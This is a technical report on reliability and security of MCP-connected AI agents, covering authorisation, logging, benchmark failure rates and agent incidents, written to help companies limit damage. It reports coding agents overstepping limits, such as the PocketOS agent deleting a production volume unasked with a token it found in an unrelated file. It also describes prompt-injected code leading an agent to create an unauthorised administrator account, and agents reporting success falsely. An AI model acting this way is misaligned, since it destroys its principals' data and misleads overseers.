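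Kale is right that mistakes have become easier. The older guidance required session identifiers to be unpredictable, whereas the newer guidance only recommends this for batch numbers and similar identifiers. Session identifiers also travelled in a message header that the model couldn't see, while a batch number is in the model's context, where hidden instructions can lead the model to send it elsewhere. On a server without a login, the danger is as Kale describes, because the server has no user to check the number against.

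In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, written for the foundation that owns the protocol, Tabata (2026) takes a calmer view and argues that the new authorisation rules only clarify how established OAuth practice applies to MCP. This fairly describes the issuer check and the rule on credentials, but Tabata doesn't discuss the identifiers that worry Kale.

### Content that too many people can reach

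An agent can reveal something it shouldn't even when the login works as intended. Suppose someone in personnel saved a salary spreadsheet years ago in a folder open to all staff. Hardly anyone would have come across it, but the assistant searches everything the clerk may open, so a question about payments to staff in March could bring it up. Because the server has followed its permissions, the remedy is to correct the folder's permissions, or to limit the search tool to selected folders, before connecting an agent.

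Read rights, like the GitHub agent's, are often too broad. A scope for reading supplier records usually covers every supplier, although the clerk's request needs only one. Model Context Protocol lists it as a common mistake for a server to rely on a token's scopes without further checks. The accounting server could also check whether the clerk handles that supplier. It can require different scopes for different inputs, so that consent to read a supplier's address does not cover its bank details. A tool that returns one record by its ID exposes less than one that searches all records.

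Shared servers add the risk that one customer sees another's data. The accounting vendor's server works for many companies and may cache recent answers to save time. If it stores an answer by question alone, without the company that asked, a second company that asks for a list of suppliers could receive the first company's list. Since July 2026, servers have had to mark certain results as public or private, to tell shared caches whether they may store them. According to Model Context Protocol, the mark applies to resources and to lists, such as the list of tools. It does not cover the results of tool calls, where most of the supplier data would be. A private result wrongly marked as public could also leak.

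The protocol's maintainers met the same problem in their extension for long-running tasks. They removed the command for listing all tasks because, without sessions, a server could not safely limit the list to one caller (Model Context Protocol, 2026). For private data, the NSA recommends running a local server where possible, which avoids sharing a server with other customers.

### What a log has to record

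Suppose the company finds in January that a payment went to the wrong supplier. An investigator needs six things from the log to reconstruct what happened.

| Item | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Clerk 114 | For whom the agent acted |
| Agent | Invoice assistant, with its model and version | Which program chose the action |
| Tool | `schedule_payment`, with a hash of its definition | Whether the tool's description had changed |
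| Inputs | Supplier S-2071, 1,840 euros, 18 December | What exactly the agent requested |
| Result | Payment scheduled, with its reference number | Whether the action took effect |
| Approval | Clerk 114 at 10:42, with the text on the screen | Whether the clerk could see what they were approving |

The log needs to record every call, including those that only read data. If an agent pays the wrong supplier, the payment's entry shows which supplier was paid, but only the entry for the earlier inbox search can show which email led the model to that supplier.

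The NSA recommends recording the exact inputs, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of each result. A hash can prove that nobody has altered a stored result, but it can't be used to identify which records leaked. A company that may have to notify affected suppliers should therefore keep the results as well, or at least the IDs of the records they contained. The log should leave out access tokens, since anyone who reads one can use it until it expires. The person's identity should come from the verified token. Client programs also state their own names in each message, but they can give any name.

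A chain of agents makes these entries harder to connect. Suppose the invoice assistant passes a disputed invoice to a purchasing agent, which calls the accounting server through its own service account. The accounting log records the purchasing agent, the purchasing agent's log records the invoice assistant, and only the assistant's host has a record of the clerk. If any of the three logs is missing, nobody can connect the payment to the person who asked for it. If the agents instead forwarded the clerk's token down the chain, the accounting log would record the clerk but might omit both agents.

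The July 2026 version documents a common way to attach a trace identifier to each message, so that monitoring software can follow a request from the host to the server and on to whatever the server calls. This helps when every program in the chain passes the identifier on unchanged, but any of them can drop or change it, so it doesn't prove who authorised the payment. To establish that, the accounting server would need a token it can verify, naming the clerk and every agent in between.

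### What the NSA criticised, and what has changed since

The NSA published its findings in May 2026, based on the November 2025 version of the protocol. The current version came out about two months later.

| NSA finding | Position since 28 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Authorisation is optional, and many implementations omit it | Still optional |
| The protocol does not mandate expiry or other control of tokens | Short lifetimes still only a recommendation; new guidance on refresh tokens |
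| Developers decide what to log, and many log little or nothing | No requirement for an audit log; a common format for trace identifiers |
| Attackers could hijack or reuse sessions | No sessions in the protocol; batch numbers and similar identifiers need the same care |
| Clients and servers cannot exchange role-based permissions | No change in the core protocol; the optional company-managed extension takes roles into account |

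The NSA slightly overstates its case on tokens. Model Context Protocol (2025) already required authorisation servers to replace refresh tokens regularly for clients that can't store a secret securely, such as most desktop applications. But neither version sets a maximum lifetime for access tokens, so one could last a year without breaking a binding rule.

The July version also deprecates a feature called Logging, which only sent diagnostic messages from a server to its client and was never an audit log.

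Without waiting for the protocol to change, a company can refuse to connect to any server that doesn't require a login, and can record every call in its own host. If it controls the authorisation server, it can also set a short lifetime for tokens. For a vendor's remote server, it has to ask the vendor how long tokens last and what the server records.

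## How often do agents complete tasks correctly when nobody is attacking?

A payment to the wrong supplier can also be an ordinary mistake. With an honest inbox, honest servers and a correct login, the invoice assistant can still fail in several ways:

- It picks the wrong tool, such as one that schedules a payment when the clerk asked only for a reminder.
- It gives the right tool a wrong input, such as the ID of another supplier with a similar name.
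- It misreads a result and pays the full invoice without subtracting a credit note.
- It stops early, after paying two of a supplier's three invoices.
- It acts on a stale document, such as an invoice that the supplier has since corrected.
- It tells the clerk that it has scheduled a payment, although the accounting server returned an error.

Few of these mistakes trigger an error message. The other supplier's ID is valid, so the accounting server accepts it, and the company may not notice until the unpaid supplier complains.

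### A thousand tasks on real servers

Researchers measure such failures with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known solutions. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks, using 36 real servers with 220 tools. Experts spent an average of 4.6 hours writing and checking each task. One task asks for the abstract of a research paper, and for the start date and reach of the company's most successful advertising campaign. The paper is in a public archive and the campaign data is in a Notion workspace, but the request mentions neither source. For each task, the model has to choose from an average of 15 tools, of which it needs about four. Nearly all the tasks (98.6%) require at least two servers.

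The researchers split each correct answer into separate facts, 4.7 on average. A second model judges whether the agent's final answer contains each fact fully, partly or not at all. The agent passes if it scores at least 75%, whatever route it took to the answer. This standard is too lenient for an accounts department. An agent can get one of four facts wrong and still pass, and under its instructions the judge can generally accept numbers within 5%, so 1,900 euros could count as correct for an invoice of 1,840.

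The models, the newest from spring 2026, passed between 40.2% and 82.2% of the tasks. Bandi and colleagues used a model to assign a main cause to each of about 6,900 failures.

| What went wrong | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Stopped early | 18.7% |
| Misunderstood the task | 15.1% |
| Combined the results wrongly | 12.0% |
| Called no tool | 10.5% |
| Did not recover from an error | 10.3% |
| Chose the wrong tool | 9.0% |
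| Misread a result | 7.6% |
| Gave a tool malformed inputs | 6.9% |
| Invented a fact, made a logical error or ignored a condition | 9.9% |

Four of these causes concern the tool calls: calling no tool, choosing the wrong one, giving it malformed inputs and not recovering from an error. They account for 36.7% of failures. The researchers attribute the other 63.3% to the model's reasoning. Checking each call against its schema would therefore miss most of these failures.

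The mix of causes differs between models. Based on the published percentages, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped early in about 84 of its 232 failures, while its successor, Opus 4.7, did so in about 8 of 209. Total failures fell by only 23, partly because failures from wrongly combined results rose from about 20 to about 52. The newer model worked for longer and made more of its mistakes at the end. These mistakes are harder for a clerk to notice because the answer looks complete.

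### Scores in late 2026

Newer models do better. In late October 2026, Scale AI, which runs MCP-Atlas, listed scores of 88.1% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, 87.2% for Claude Fable 5.1, 85.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 81.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The margin of error is about two points, so the order of the top three is uncertain. LLM Reference's *MCP-Atlas*, a page that collects scores, has a higher figure of 89.2%, which comes from one of Meta's own model cards. Even with that score, the best on record, an agent fails about one task in nine under the lenient standard. Scale AI's list had no results yet for Claude Fable 5.2 or for the GPT-6 and Gemini 4 models.

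Test conditions also affect the score. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.3% on an earlier version of the list and 69.8% on the current one. Between the two versions, Scale AI changed the judge, began retrying calls after temporary errors and allowed agents more calls per task.

### Longer tasks and stricter scoring

*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder standard. Its software lets an agent pursue a goal on live servers and records every call. It then derives a list of effects that any solution must produce, such as fetching one year of share prices, from each successful run. Other agents attempt the task using the recorded responses, and the software checks whether they produced those effects instead of checking the wording of their answers. An agent solves a task only if it succeeds in all three of its attempts.

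The study covered 24 models and 750 tasks on 121 servers. The best model, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, solved 51.2% of the tasks, and 31% were not solved by any model. The average success rate across all models was 39% for tasks with a chain of one or two tools, 23% for three or four, and 13% for five or more.

These averages are a poor guide to how well a leading model would perform at a company. Fourteen of the 24 models are very small, and none is a flagship from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The scoring also fails an agent that takes a valid route the first agent never recorded. People who reviewed one model's results confirmed 95% of the passes, but they would also have passed 230 of the 461 attempts that the software had failed. Longer tasks have more checkpoints where a valid route can be marked wrong, so the scoring may account for part of the fall from 39% to 13%.

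An older test with different scoring shows a similar decline. *MCPAgentBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave 11 models from 2025 a list of 20 tools and compared their calls with a single fixed solution. The average score was 91% for everyday tasks that needed one tool and 50% for those that needed several. For professional tasks, the averages were 86% and 35%.

Kamiński and colleagues also measured how quickly information goes stale. They repeated recorded calls on the live servers, and of the 938 that completed, only 33% returned the same result. Almost all the others still worked but returned something different. An assistant that relies on a supplier record from earlier in a long conversation may therefore use old data without any sign of a fault. It should fetch the record again just before it pays.

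### Tasks in workplace applications

The invoice assistant works with a company's own messages and records, which public tests seldom cover. In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) simulated 12 servers that handle this kind of data, including Slack, Notion, email and the office suite Lark. They recorded how the real tools responded to valid and invalid calls, then had a model write programs to imitate them. For 50 real calls to Lark, the simulation matched whether the call succeeded or failed 94% of the time.

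The 173 tasks leave out details that the agent can look up, such as a colleague's user ID. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best in the main comparison, but it got only 38.7% of the intermediate steps right and scored above 80% on only about one task in ten. Most of the models date from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the failures are instructive. In one task, the user wanted to send a message to a supervisor who was on Lark. The agent sent it through a different application to a recipient it had invented, then stopped. In another, the agent had a colleague's phone number and needed her user ID to schedule a meeting. Weaker models often skipped the lookup and entered the phone number as the ID, or made one up.

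An accounts clerk leaves out the same sort of detail. "Pay the paper people" is clear to a colleague, but the assistant has to work out which supplier the clerk means. If two supplier records match, it should ask the clerk which one to pay.

### Why small error rates add up

If each step of a task succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *n* steps succeed with probability *pⁿ*. At 98% reliability per step, an agent completes a 20-step task about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). To complete 95% of such tasks, it would need about 99.7% reliability at every step.

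Real steps are not independent, so the true figure can be higher or lower. Errors often cluster in unusual cases. Suppose four invoices in five are routine and the assistant never makes a mistake on them. On the fifth, perhaps one in a foreign currency, each step is only 90% reliable. The average reliability per step is still 98%, but the assistant completes about 82% of the 20-step tasks. The company could send the unusual invoices to a clerk if it can recognise them in advance.

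When steps build on each other, agents can succeed less often than their accuracy on single calls predicts. On professional tasks in MCPAgentBench, the models scored 86% with one tool, which would predict 74% for two independent calls. They scored 62% when the two calls could run side by side, and 48% when the second needed the result of the first. The prediction leaves out the work of recognising that both calls are needed and how they fit together. Long tasks also fill the context with earlier results, and in MCP-Persona, Wang and colleagues found that agents lost track of their original instructions as these results accumulated.

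Checking each step can recover much of the loss. If a check catches a share *c* of the errors and the agent retries the step once after each caught error, each step succeeds with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*cp*. At 98% per step, catching half of the errors raises the success rate of a 20-step task from 67% to about 81%, and catching 80% raises it to about 92%. This assumes that the second try is as likely to succeed as the first. If the model misunderstood the invoice, it may repeat the mistake.

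The check should therefore use information that the model did not produce. Ordinary code can compare the payment with the purchase order, or look up the scheduled payment before the assistant reports success. Asking the same model to check its own work is weaker, because it may misread the invoice the same way twice. Retrying is safe only for some actions, since retrying a payment could pay the supplier twice.

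### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent that completes a task 90% of the time has a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.1³) of succeeding at least once in three independent tries, but a 72.9% chance (0.9³) of succeeding in all three. A published score therefore means little without knowing how many tries the agent had and how many had to succeed.

Claude Fable 5.1's success rate on a September 2026 programming test depends on whether it must pass a task once or every time. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular web framework, ran the model three times on each of 21 coding tasks and reported that it passed 58 of the 63 runs (92%). It passed 20 tasks (95%) at least once. The task it never passed accounts for three of the five failures, and the other two fell on one or two tasks, so it passed 18 or 19 tasks (86% or 90%) every time.

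In DynamicMCPBench, Qwen3.7-Max succeeded in 58.9% of single attempts and solved 51.2% of the tasks in all three attempts. If every attempt had an independent 58.9% chance of success, it would have solved only about 20% of the tasks all three times. It mostly failed on the same tasks each time, so a company can find many of an agent's weak points by running its own typical tasks several times. DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded in 57.8% of single attempts but solved only 46.4% of the tasks all three times, so comparing the two models on one run per task would have missed most of the difference between them.

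Succeeding at least once in several attempts is enough when someone can easily recognise a good result and discard the bad ones. A programmer with reliable tests can ask for three versions of a function and keep the one that passes. The accounts department needs the assistant to succeed every time, because a payment takes effect on the first try. Even if the assistant handled each invoice correctly 99% of the time, a department that pays 50 invoices a week would have no mistakes in only about 61% of weeks.

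### What the tools themselves contribute

Some failures occur because a server describes its tools poorly. A description such as "handles payments" does not specify whether the tool schedules a transfer, sends it immediately or only looks it up. Kamiński and colleagues cite a survey by Hasan and colleagues in which 97% of tool descriptions had at least one flaw.

Better documentation sometimes helps agents complete tasks. Wang and colleagues gave agents written guides, called skills, with more detail on what the tools do and what inputs they take. On the Lark tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 69.6% of the steps correctly without a guide, 73.2% with a popular downloaded one and 78.6% with the researchers' improved version. On tasks for the social network Rednote, its score fell from 18.8% to 15.6%. Server authors therefore need to test new descriptions on real tasks, because text that is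 clearer to people may not improve an agent's results.

Agents rarely confused tools with overlapping names. In DynamicMCPBench, they called the right tool on the wrong server in only 0.2% of runs, although half of the unneeded tools had the same name as a tool on another server. In a further experiment on five models, the rate stayed around 1% even when all the unneeded tools were look-alikes. The tool lists were short and came from honest servers, so the result does not cover deliberate name copying.

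Error messages affect whether an agent can recover from a mistake. If the assistant enters a supplier's phone number as the ID, the server should reply that the ID must come from the supplier record and name the tool for finding it. A reply of "invalid request" gives the model no information about how to correct the mistake. The server should also distinguish a payment it has received from one it has scheduled. If it returns "OK" for both, the assistant may report success too early.

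### Too many tools, and searching for the right ones

Every tool definition takes up space in the context and gives the model another option to consider. In MCP-Persona, GPT-5 carried out 29.3% of the steps correctly when it had all the tools, and 46.2% when it had only those from the servers the task required. But two of the five models tested this way did slightly worse with the shorter list.

A company with hundreds of tools can use software to search for the ones that suit each request and give the model only those. Kamiński and colleagues tried this on 150 tasks with a catalogue of 1,168 tools. Their search compared the wording of the request with each tool's name and description and selected the closest matches. The table shows the results for MiniMax-M3, the only model they also tested with the full catalogue.

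| Tools given to the model | Tasks for which it had all the necessary tools | Tasks solved in one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| The necessary tools and a few others | 100% | 44.0% |
| All 1,168 | 100% | 36.0% |
| The 32 closest matches | 75.3% | 36.7% |
| The 16 closest matches | 62.7% | 31.3% |
| The 8 closest matches | 48.0% | 24.0% |
| The 4 closest matches | 36.7% | 18.0% |

The model scored eight points lower with the full catalogue than with a hand-picked list, although with 150 tasks each figure has a margin of error of about eight points. The full catalogue also made each request 10 to 30 times as long. A narrow search did more harm, because it often missed a tool that the task required. Across all four models in the experiment, agents made 1,905 attempts without a necessary tool, and only one succeeded.

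The search ran once, before the agent started work. An agent that can search again when it notices it is missing a tool might do better, but the experiment did not test that. For the invoice assistant, which might regularly use perhaps a dozen tools, the simplest solution is for someone in the company to choose a fixed list.

### Letting the model write a program

Another way to save space is to have the model write a short program that calls the tools, an approach that Anthropic and Cloudflare have both introduced. Suppose the clerk asks which invoices from December don't match their purchase orders. Instead of writing a separate call for each order, the model could write this:

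```python
unmatched = []
for invoice in email.find_invoices(since="2026-12-01"):
    order = accounting.find_order(invoice.order_number)
    if order is None or order.amount != invoice.amount:
        unmatched.append(invoice.number)
print(unmatched)
```

The program goes through the invoices, looks up each order, and keeps the number of any invoice that has no matching order or whose amount differs from the order's. It runs in a sandbox, and only the final list enters the model's context. With 200 invoices, looking up each order in a separate call would put 200 orders into the context. The program also passes the order numbers directly from one tool to the other, so the model cannot miscopy them.

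*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that make single tool calls with agents that write programs to call the tools, using 34 tasks and ten servers. The agents that wrote programs used fewer tokens and less time on average. They usually needed one round, while agents making single calls often took dozens. The savings grew with the number of servers. Judges based on GPT-4o rated the results as similar in quality in most cases. The study tested only GPT-4o and two versions of GPT-4.1, all old models, so a current model might do better with either method.

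Programs did worse on some tasks with three servers, typically because the model had left out a condition that was needed later. A program has to cover every case in advance, and one wrong assumption affects the whole batch. If the program above ignores credit notes, it will give the wrong answer for every invoice that has one. Some runs were also unusually slow, mainly because the agent spent a long time looking for tools.

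Agents that write programs also create a security risk, because the company runs code that a model wrote after reading text from outside. An attacker who influences that text may influence the code. Felendler and colleagues demonstrated four attacks and report that two of them worked only against agents that write programs. In one, a false error message led the agent to create an unauthorised administrator account when it rewrote its program. In the other, a tool returned another person's data, and the program passed it on unnoticed. This second attack is less specific to programs than they suggest, because an agent that makes single calls can also trust a false result.

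None of the four attacks had to break out of the sandbox, since they used only tools the program could already call. The company could let the assistant write programs that compare invoices with orders, but give those programs no access to the payment and email tools. Single calls are better for a disputed invoice, where the next step depends on what the supplier wrote.

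## How can a mistaken action be prevented from causing lasting damage?

Even the best agents fail some of their tasks, so a company also has to limit the damage a single wrong call can do. In several accidents reported in 2026, coding agents deleted live data. The model made a mistake each time, but the damage also depended on what the agent could access and how the tools carried out its commands.

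### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS supplies software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026 its coding agent, the editor Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live one that its customers depend on. The founder, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* about 30 hours later. Railway, which hosted the database, replied in a post by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Together the two accounts give this sequence:

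1. The agent was working in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it ran into a credential that did not match.
2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database. Nobody had asked for a deletion.
3. It looked for a credential and found an access token for Railway's API in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage its internet domain names.
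4. It sent Railway one request with the volume's ID. The volume held the production data, and Railway deleted it immediately.

The model's error was to act on a guess. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Models write such explanations after the event, so this is weak evidence of what caused the action. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested. Read strictly, that rule covered only Git, a program that stores the history of a project's files, but Crane is right more broadly that a written rule is advice that nothing forces the model to follow.

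The guess could damage production because the token gave access to everything in the PocketOS account. Crane wrote that every Railway token gave this much access. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also offered tokens limited to a single workspace or project, but its website did not make the choice obvious. A token restricted to staging would have prevented this deletion. However, Crane is right that none of these token types was limited to one kind of operation, such as managing domains.

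Railway's API deleted volumes immediately, without requiring confirmation, whereas volumes deleted in its dashboard stayed recoverable for 48 hours. Eleven days before this incident, another customer had deleted the wrong volume, and a Railway employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, as documented.

Railway kept PocketOS's ordinary backups with the volume, so they disappeared along with it. PocketOS first restored a copy that was three months old, and its customers spent that Saturday serving people whose reservations they could not see. But Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, and Abdelwahab reports that PocketOS got all its data back. Crane confirmed the recovery on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Later reports of permanent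 loss seem to describe the situation before that date. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its API and to the backups.

### A production database mistaken for a test one

In July a developer gave Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, direct access to the production database of a personal website. The agent was repairing the database's structure with Prisma, a tool that compares the structure a program expects with the one the database has. Older versions of Prisma make this comparison using a "shadow" database, a disposable copy that they wipe at the start of every run. The agent entered the production database's address as the shadow database's, so Prisma wiped the production database. The main source for the case is the developer's post on Reddit, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates it to 28 July.

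All 22 tables lost their contents, and two disappeared altogether because Prisma rebuilt the database from outdated files that did not include them (Antipov, 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*). The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

Here the model's error was one wrong address. The developer had given the agent permission to change the live database and run commands unsupervised. The interface made the error easy to miss, because the command's name, `prisma migrate diff`, suggests that it only compares two things. A safeguard that looked for words such as "delete" or "drop" would have allowed the command.

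Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, blames tools more than agents for such accidents. Madden writes for Prisma and is promoting its new version, but the argument also counts against the company's earlier product. Prisma 8 compares two versions of the database structure without connecting to any database, so there is no shadow database to misconfigure. Madden concedes that an agent with the production password could still connect directly and run any command.

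### Two cases with weaker evidence

The September case rests on a single Reddit post that has since disappeared, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. A developer said that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds while rebuilding a test folder. The folder contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to another location, and the agent followed them into the real files (InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026)). If the account is accurate, the model treated the links as copies, it had permission to delete the originals, and the deletion took effect at once. The project's Git history, stored on the same computer, was also damaged, and there was no remote backup.

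The loss of a finished season of a reality television series at the Swedish broadcaster TV4 should not be counted as an agent failure, although the newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported in October that an AI agent had deleted it. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 investigated and found human error and a failed backup, with no AI involved.

### Why collections of incidents cannot give a failure rate

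The security company Cyera has compiled the largest of these lists. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) sorted 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026 with an AI model and reviewed the results by hand. They counted 188 cases in which an AI system harmed an organisation with no attacker involved.

Calculating a failure rate also requires the number of tasks that agents carried out, which nobody has counted. The 188 cases would mean a rate of about one in 5,300 if agents had carried out a million tasks, but one in 5.3 million if they had carried out a billion. Cyera found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a steep rise from December. Wider use of agents or greater press interest could explain that rise even if agents were becoming more reliable.

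The count of cases is uncertain too. Halamish and Tokarev believe that companies conceal many incidents, which would make the true number higher. But their three categories add up to 218, not 188, perhaps because some cases appear twice. Three supposedly separate cases each involve a bill of exactly $47,000, so they may be versions of one story. Halamish and Tokarev also describe some of PocketOS's data as permanently lost, and the AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss". Such collections are more useful for finding out what can go wrong than for counting incidents. Deleted data and code make up Cyera's largest group of damaging incidents, with 65 cases.

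### How to pay once when the reply is lost

An agent can also do damage by repeating a correct action. Suppose the invoice assistant tries to schedule a payment of 1,840 euros to the paper supplier, but the connection fails before the accounting server's reply arrives. The host cannot determine whether the request or the reply was lost. The company may pay twice if the assistant tries again, but the supplier may go unpaid if it doesn't.

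The solution is to make the payment idempotent, so that it has the same effect whether the call runs once or several times. The server cannot do this by rejecting identical requests, because the company might owe the same supplier 1,840 euros for two different orders. It needs a key that is unique to each debt. In this simplified version, the payment tool also takes the invoice number, and the server builds the key itself:

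```python
def schedule_payment(supplier_id, invoice_no, amount, pay_on):
    key = supplier_id + "/" + invoice_no
    details = (amount, pay_on)
    with database.transaction():
        earlier = payments.find(key)
        if earlier is None:
            return payments.add(key, details)
        if earlier.details == details:
            return earlier
        raise Error("This invoice already has a payment with other details.")
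```

1. The model calls the tool for invoice 4417. The server builds the key `S-2071/4417`, finds no payment under it, and saves the key and the payment together.
2. The reply gets lost, and the host reports a timeout to the model.
3. The model writes the call again. The server builds the same key, finds the first payment and returns it without creating another.
4. The assistant tells the clerk, correctly, that the payment is scheduled.

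Saving the key and the payment in one transaction ensures that the server stores both or neither. The database must also reject duplicate keys, in case two calls arrive at the same moment.

A key that the host generates at random for each attempt would fail at step 3, because the second call would carry a new key and the server would treat it as a new payment. Ordinary software can avoid this by saving its key and sending it again. An agent is less predictable, because the model may write the second call from scratch, or a colleague may ask for the same payment the next day in a new conversation. The invoice is the only thing all these attempts have in common.

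The key should not include the amount. If the model misread 1,840 as 1,480 on the second attempt, a key containing the amount would change and the server would pay again, whereas the code above returns an error. An invoice payable in instalments needs an instalment number in its key. The server also has to keep keys for as long as somebody might resubmit an invoice, and allow a new attempt once the bank has definitely rejected a payment. Replies can also get lost between the server and the bank, which creates the same problem there. The key does not detect fraud, so a dishonest supplier could send the same bill again under a new number.

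### What MCP leaves to the server's author

TinyFish's *The protocol learned to stop and ask* quotes the NSA's May 2026 guidance that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP". This became a more pressing issue with the July 2026 version, which made repeating a call a normal part of the protocol.

The change affects tools that need more information partway through a call. Previously, the original request stayed open while the server waited for the answers (Körbächer, 2026, *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*). Now the server ends the request with a result marked `input_required`, which contains its questions. The client collects the answers and sends them with a repeat of the original call. It also returns a field called `requestState`, in which the server can put its progress, so the server doesn't have to store anything itself between the two calls (Model Context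 Protocol).

Suppose the accounting server schedules the payment and then asks whether to notify the supplier. When the clerk answers, the client repeats the whole payment call, and a server that doesn't check for repeats pays twice even though no message was lost. The model cannot prevent this, because client software can repeat the call automatically, as the official Ruby kit does according to Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results*. The server should therefore ask all its questions before it changes anything. CometAPI's *MCP 2026-07-28 Migration Guide* gives the same advice for purchases and deletions, and also recommends an idempotency key or a staged operation.

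Neither of two protocol features, the `id` in each message and `requestState`, can replace the key. In client code by the developer felixweinberger, the repeated call gets a new `id`. With `requestState`, if the reply to the second call gets lost, the client may send the same state and answers again, and a server that stores nothing between calls will pay again. The server therefore needs a lasting record of the payments it has made, even though it can ask questions without storing anything.

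The optional extension for long-running tasks solves part of the problem. The server returns a task identifier, which the client can safely use to request the result repeatedly (Model Context Protocol). But if the reply containing the identifier is lost, the client cannot look it up, because the extension no longer has a command for listing tasks, and starting the task again is safe only with an idempotency key.

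### Previews, drafts and delays

A preview lists the effects of an action before it runs. For a batch of payments, the accounting server could return each supplier and amount along with the total. The preview is reliable only if the server carries out exactly that list and refuses if the records have changed since the preview. Prisma 8 works this way when it updates a development database. It lists each operation that would destroy data, and the user's consent covers only those operations. Older tools had a flag that allowed any data loss, and their error messages named it. Madden describes an agent that dropped 87 tables in a production database after such a message.

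The assistant can prepare a payment or email as a draft, which is then released in a separate step. The company can withhold the release tool from the assistant, so a mistaken draft wastes only the time it takes to discard it. Railway uses the same approach for infrastructure, so changes made in its dashboard take effect only when someone deploys them.

Delayed deletion helps with mistakes that nobody noticed in advance. The system hides or marks the data and removes it only after a fixed period. Every deletion route has to include the delay. Railway's engineers had built the delay into the process for applying dashboard changes (Abdelwahab), but the agent used another route.

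When deletion is delayed, the system also needs to make the delay clear. *Detached volumes can't be deleted* (meirelon) describes a Railway user who saw a deleted volume still on the list, concluded that the command had failed and kept repeating it. An agent could make the same mistake and then look for a more forceful command. The response to a delete command should therefore state when the volume will be permanently deleted. Railway also emails a link for restoring the volume, but this helps only if a person reads it in time. A 48-hour window that starts on Friday afternoon ends on Sunday, so the email may go unread over the weekend. The invoice assistant should not be the only reader of that inbox.

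### Separate credentials for testing

A test environment protects live data only if its credentials do not work anywhere else. If the agent in the July case had used a password valid only for a test database, it would have received a login error when it tried the production address. The company must also keep production credentials out of files that the agent can read, because the PocketOS agent found its token by searching.

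Railway now recommends its MCP server, which gives agents short-lived tokens for chosen projects and stores no tokens on disk. An agent can still misuse a permitted tool, and one that can also run commands may find an old token. Abdelwahab therefore goes too far in claiming that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

Test copies need to be set up as carefully as credentials. In the September case, the test folder contained links to the live files, so deleting the "copy" deleted the files themselves. An operating system account with read-only access to the live files would have blocked the deletion even if the agent had misunderstood the links.

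### Limits on volume and spending

A usage limit caps the damage from mistakes that no other check catches. Halamish and Tokarev list a coding agent that spent $4,200 in three hours by retrying a failed operation, and a data job that made 2.3 million API calls over a weekend. The coding agent spent an average of $1,400 an hour, so a daily limit of $50 would have stopped it after about two minutes if the limit cut off the service rather than just sending a warning.

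The accounting server could refuse any payment from the invoice assistant above 5,000 euros and any that would take the day's total above 20,000. The daily limit is needed because the assistant might split a large sum into several payments. If the company reconciles its accounts after every five payment days, the assistant can misdirect at most 100,000 euros before someone checks. Daily reconciliation reduces this to 20,000. The server has to keep the running total across all conversations, since an agent that starts a new one has no record of what it spent earlier.

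Databases can have similar limits. In Prisma 8, developers can block delete commands that do not specify which rows to delete, and can stop queries that exceed a set number of rows or a time limit.

### Repairing the damage afterwards

Where a system has no undo function, a compensating action can offset the original one. The assistant can cancel a scheduled payment, or the supplier can issue a refund. If a batch of twelve payments fails after the seventh, the server can cancel the seven or, if each invoice has its own key, run the batch again without duplicating payments. Each tool should return the identifier needed to cancel its action. Compensation can be incomplete because a refund depends on the recipient and the bank may keep its fee.

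Backups are for damage that nobody can reverse step by step. They should be kept in a separate account whose credentials the agent cannot obtain, and the agent's own account should not have permission to delete them. The company also has to practise restoring them, because a backup can fail unnoticed, as TV4 discovered.

Even a good backup returns only one system to an earlier state. After PocketOS restored its three-month-old backup, some customers were missing from its database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them. If the invoice company restored last night's backup of its accounting database, today's payments would vanish from its records but not from the bank's. The idempotency keys for those payments would vanish too, so the assistant could pay the same invoices again. The company should switch off payments until it has compared the restored records with the bank's.

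### Actions that nobody can undo

Some effects leave the company's control, and no design can bring them back.

| Mistake | While the company still controls it | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to the wrong supplier | Cancel it before the payment date | Ask for the money back |
| Email to the wrong person | Stop it while the server holds it in the outbox | Send a correction |
| Private data sent to an outsider | Block the message | Inform the people affected; the outsider may keep a copy |
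| Leaked access token | Block the message | Revoke the token and check how anyone used it |

A designer can at best delay the moment when these actions become irreversible, for example by holding outgoing emails for ten minutes. The delay helps only if someone notices the mistake in that time. It does little against data theft unless a person or a program examines the message before it leaves.

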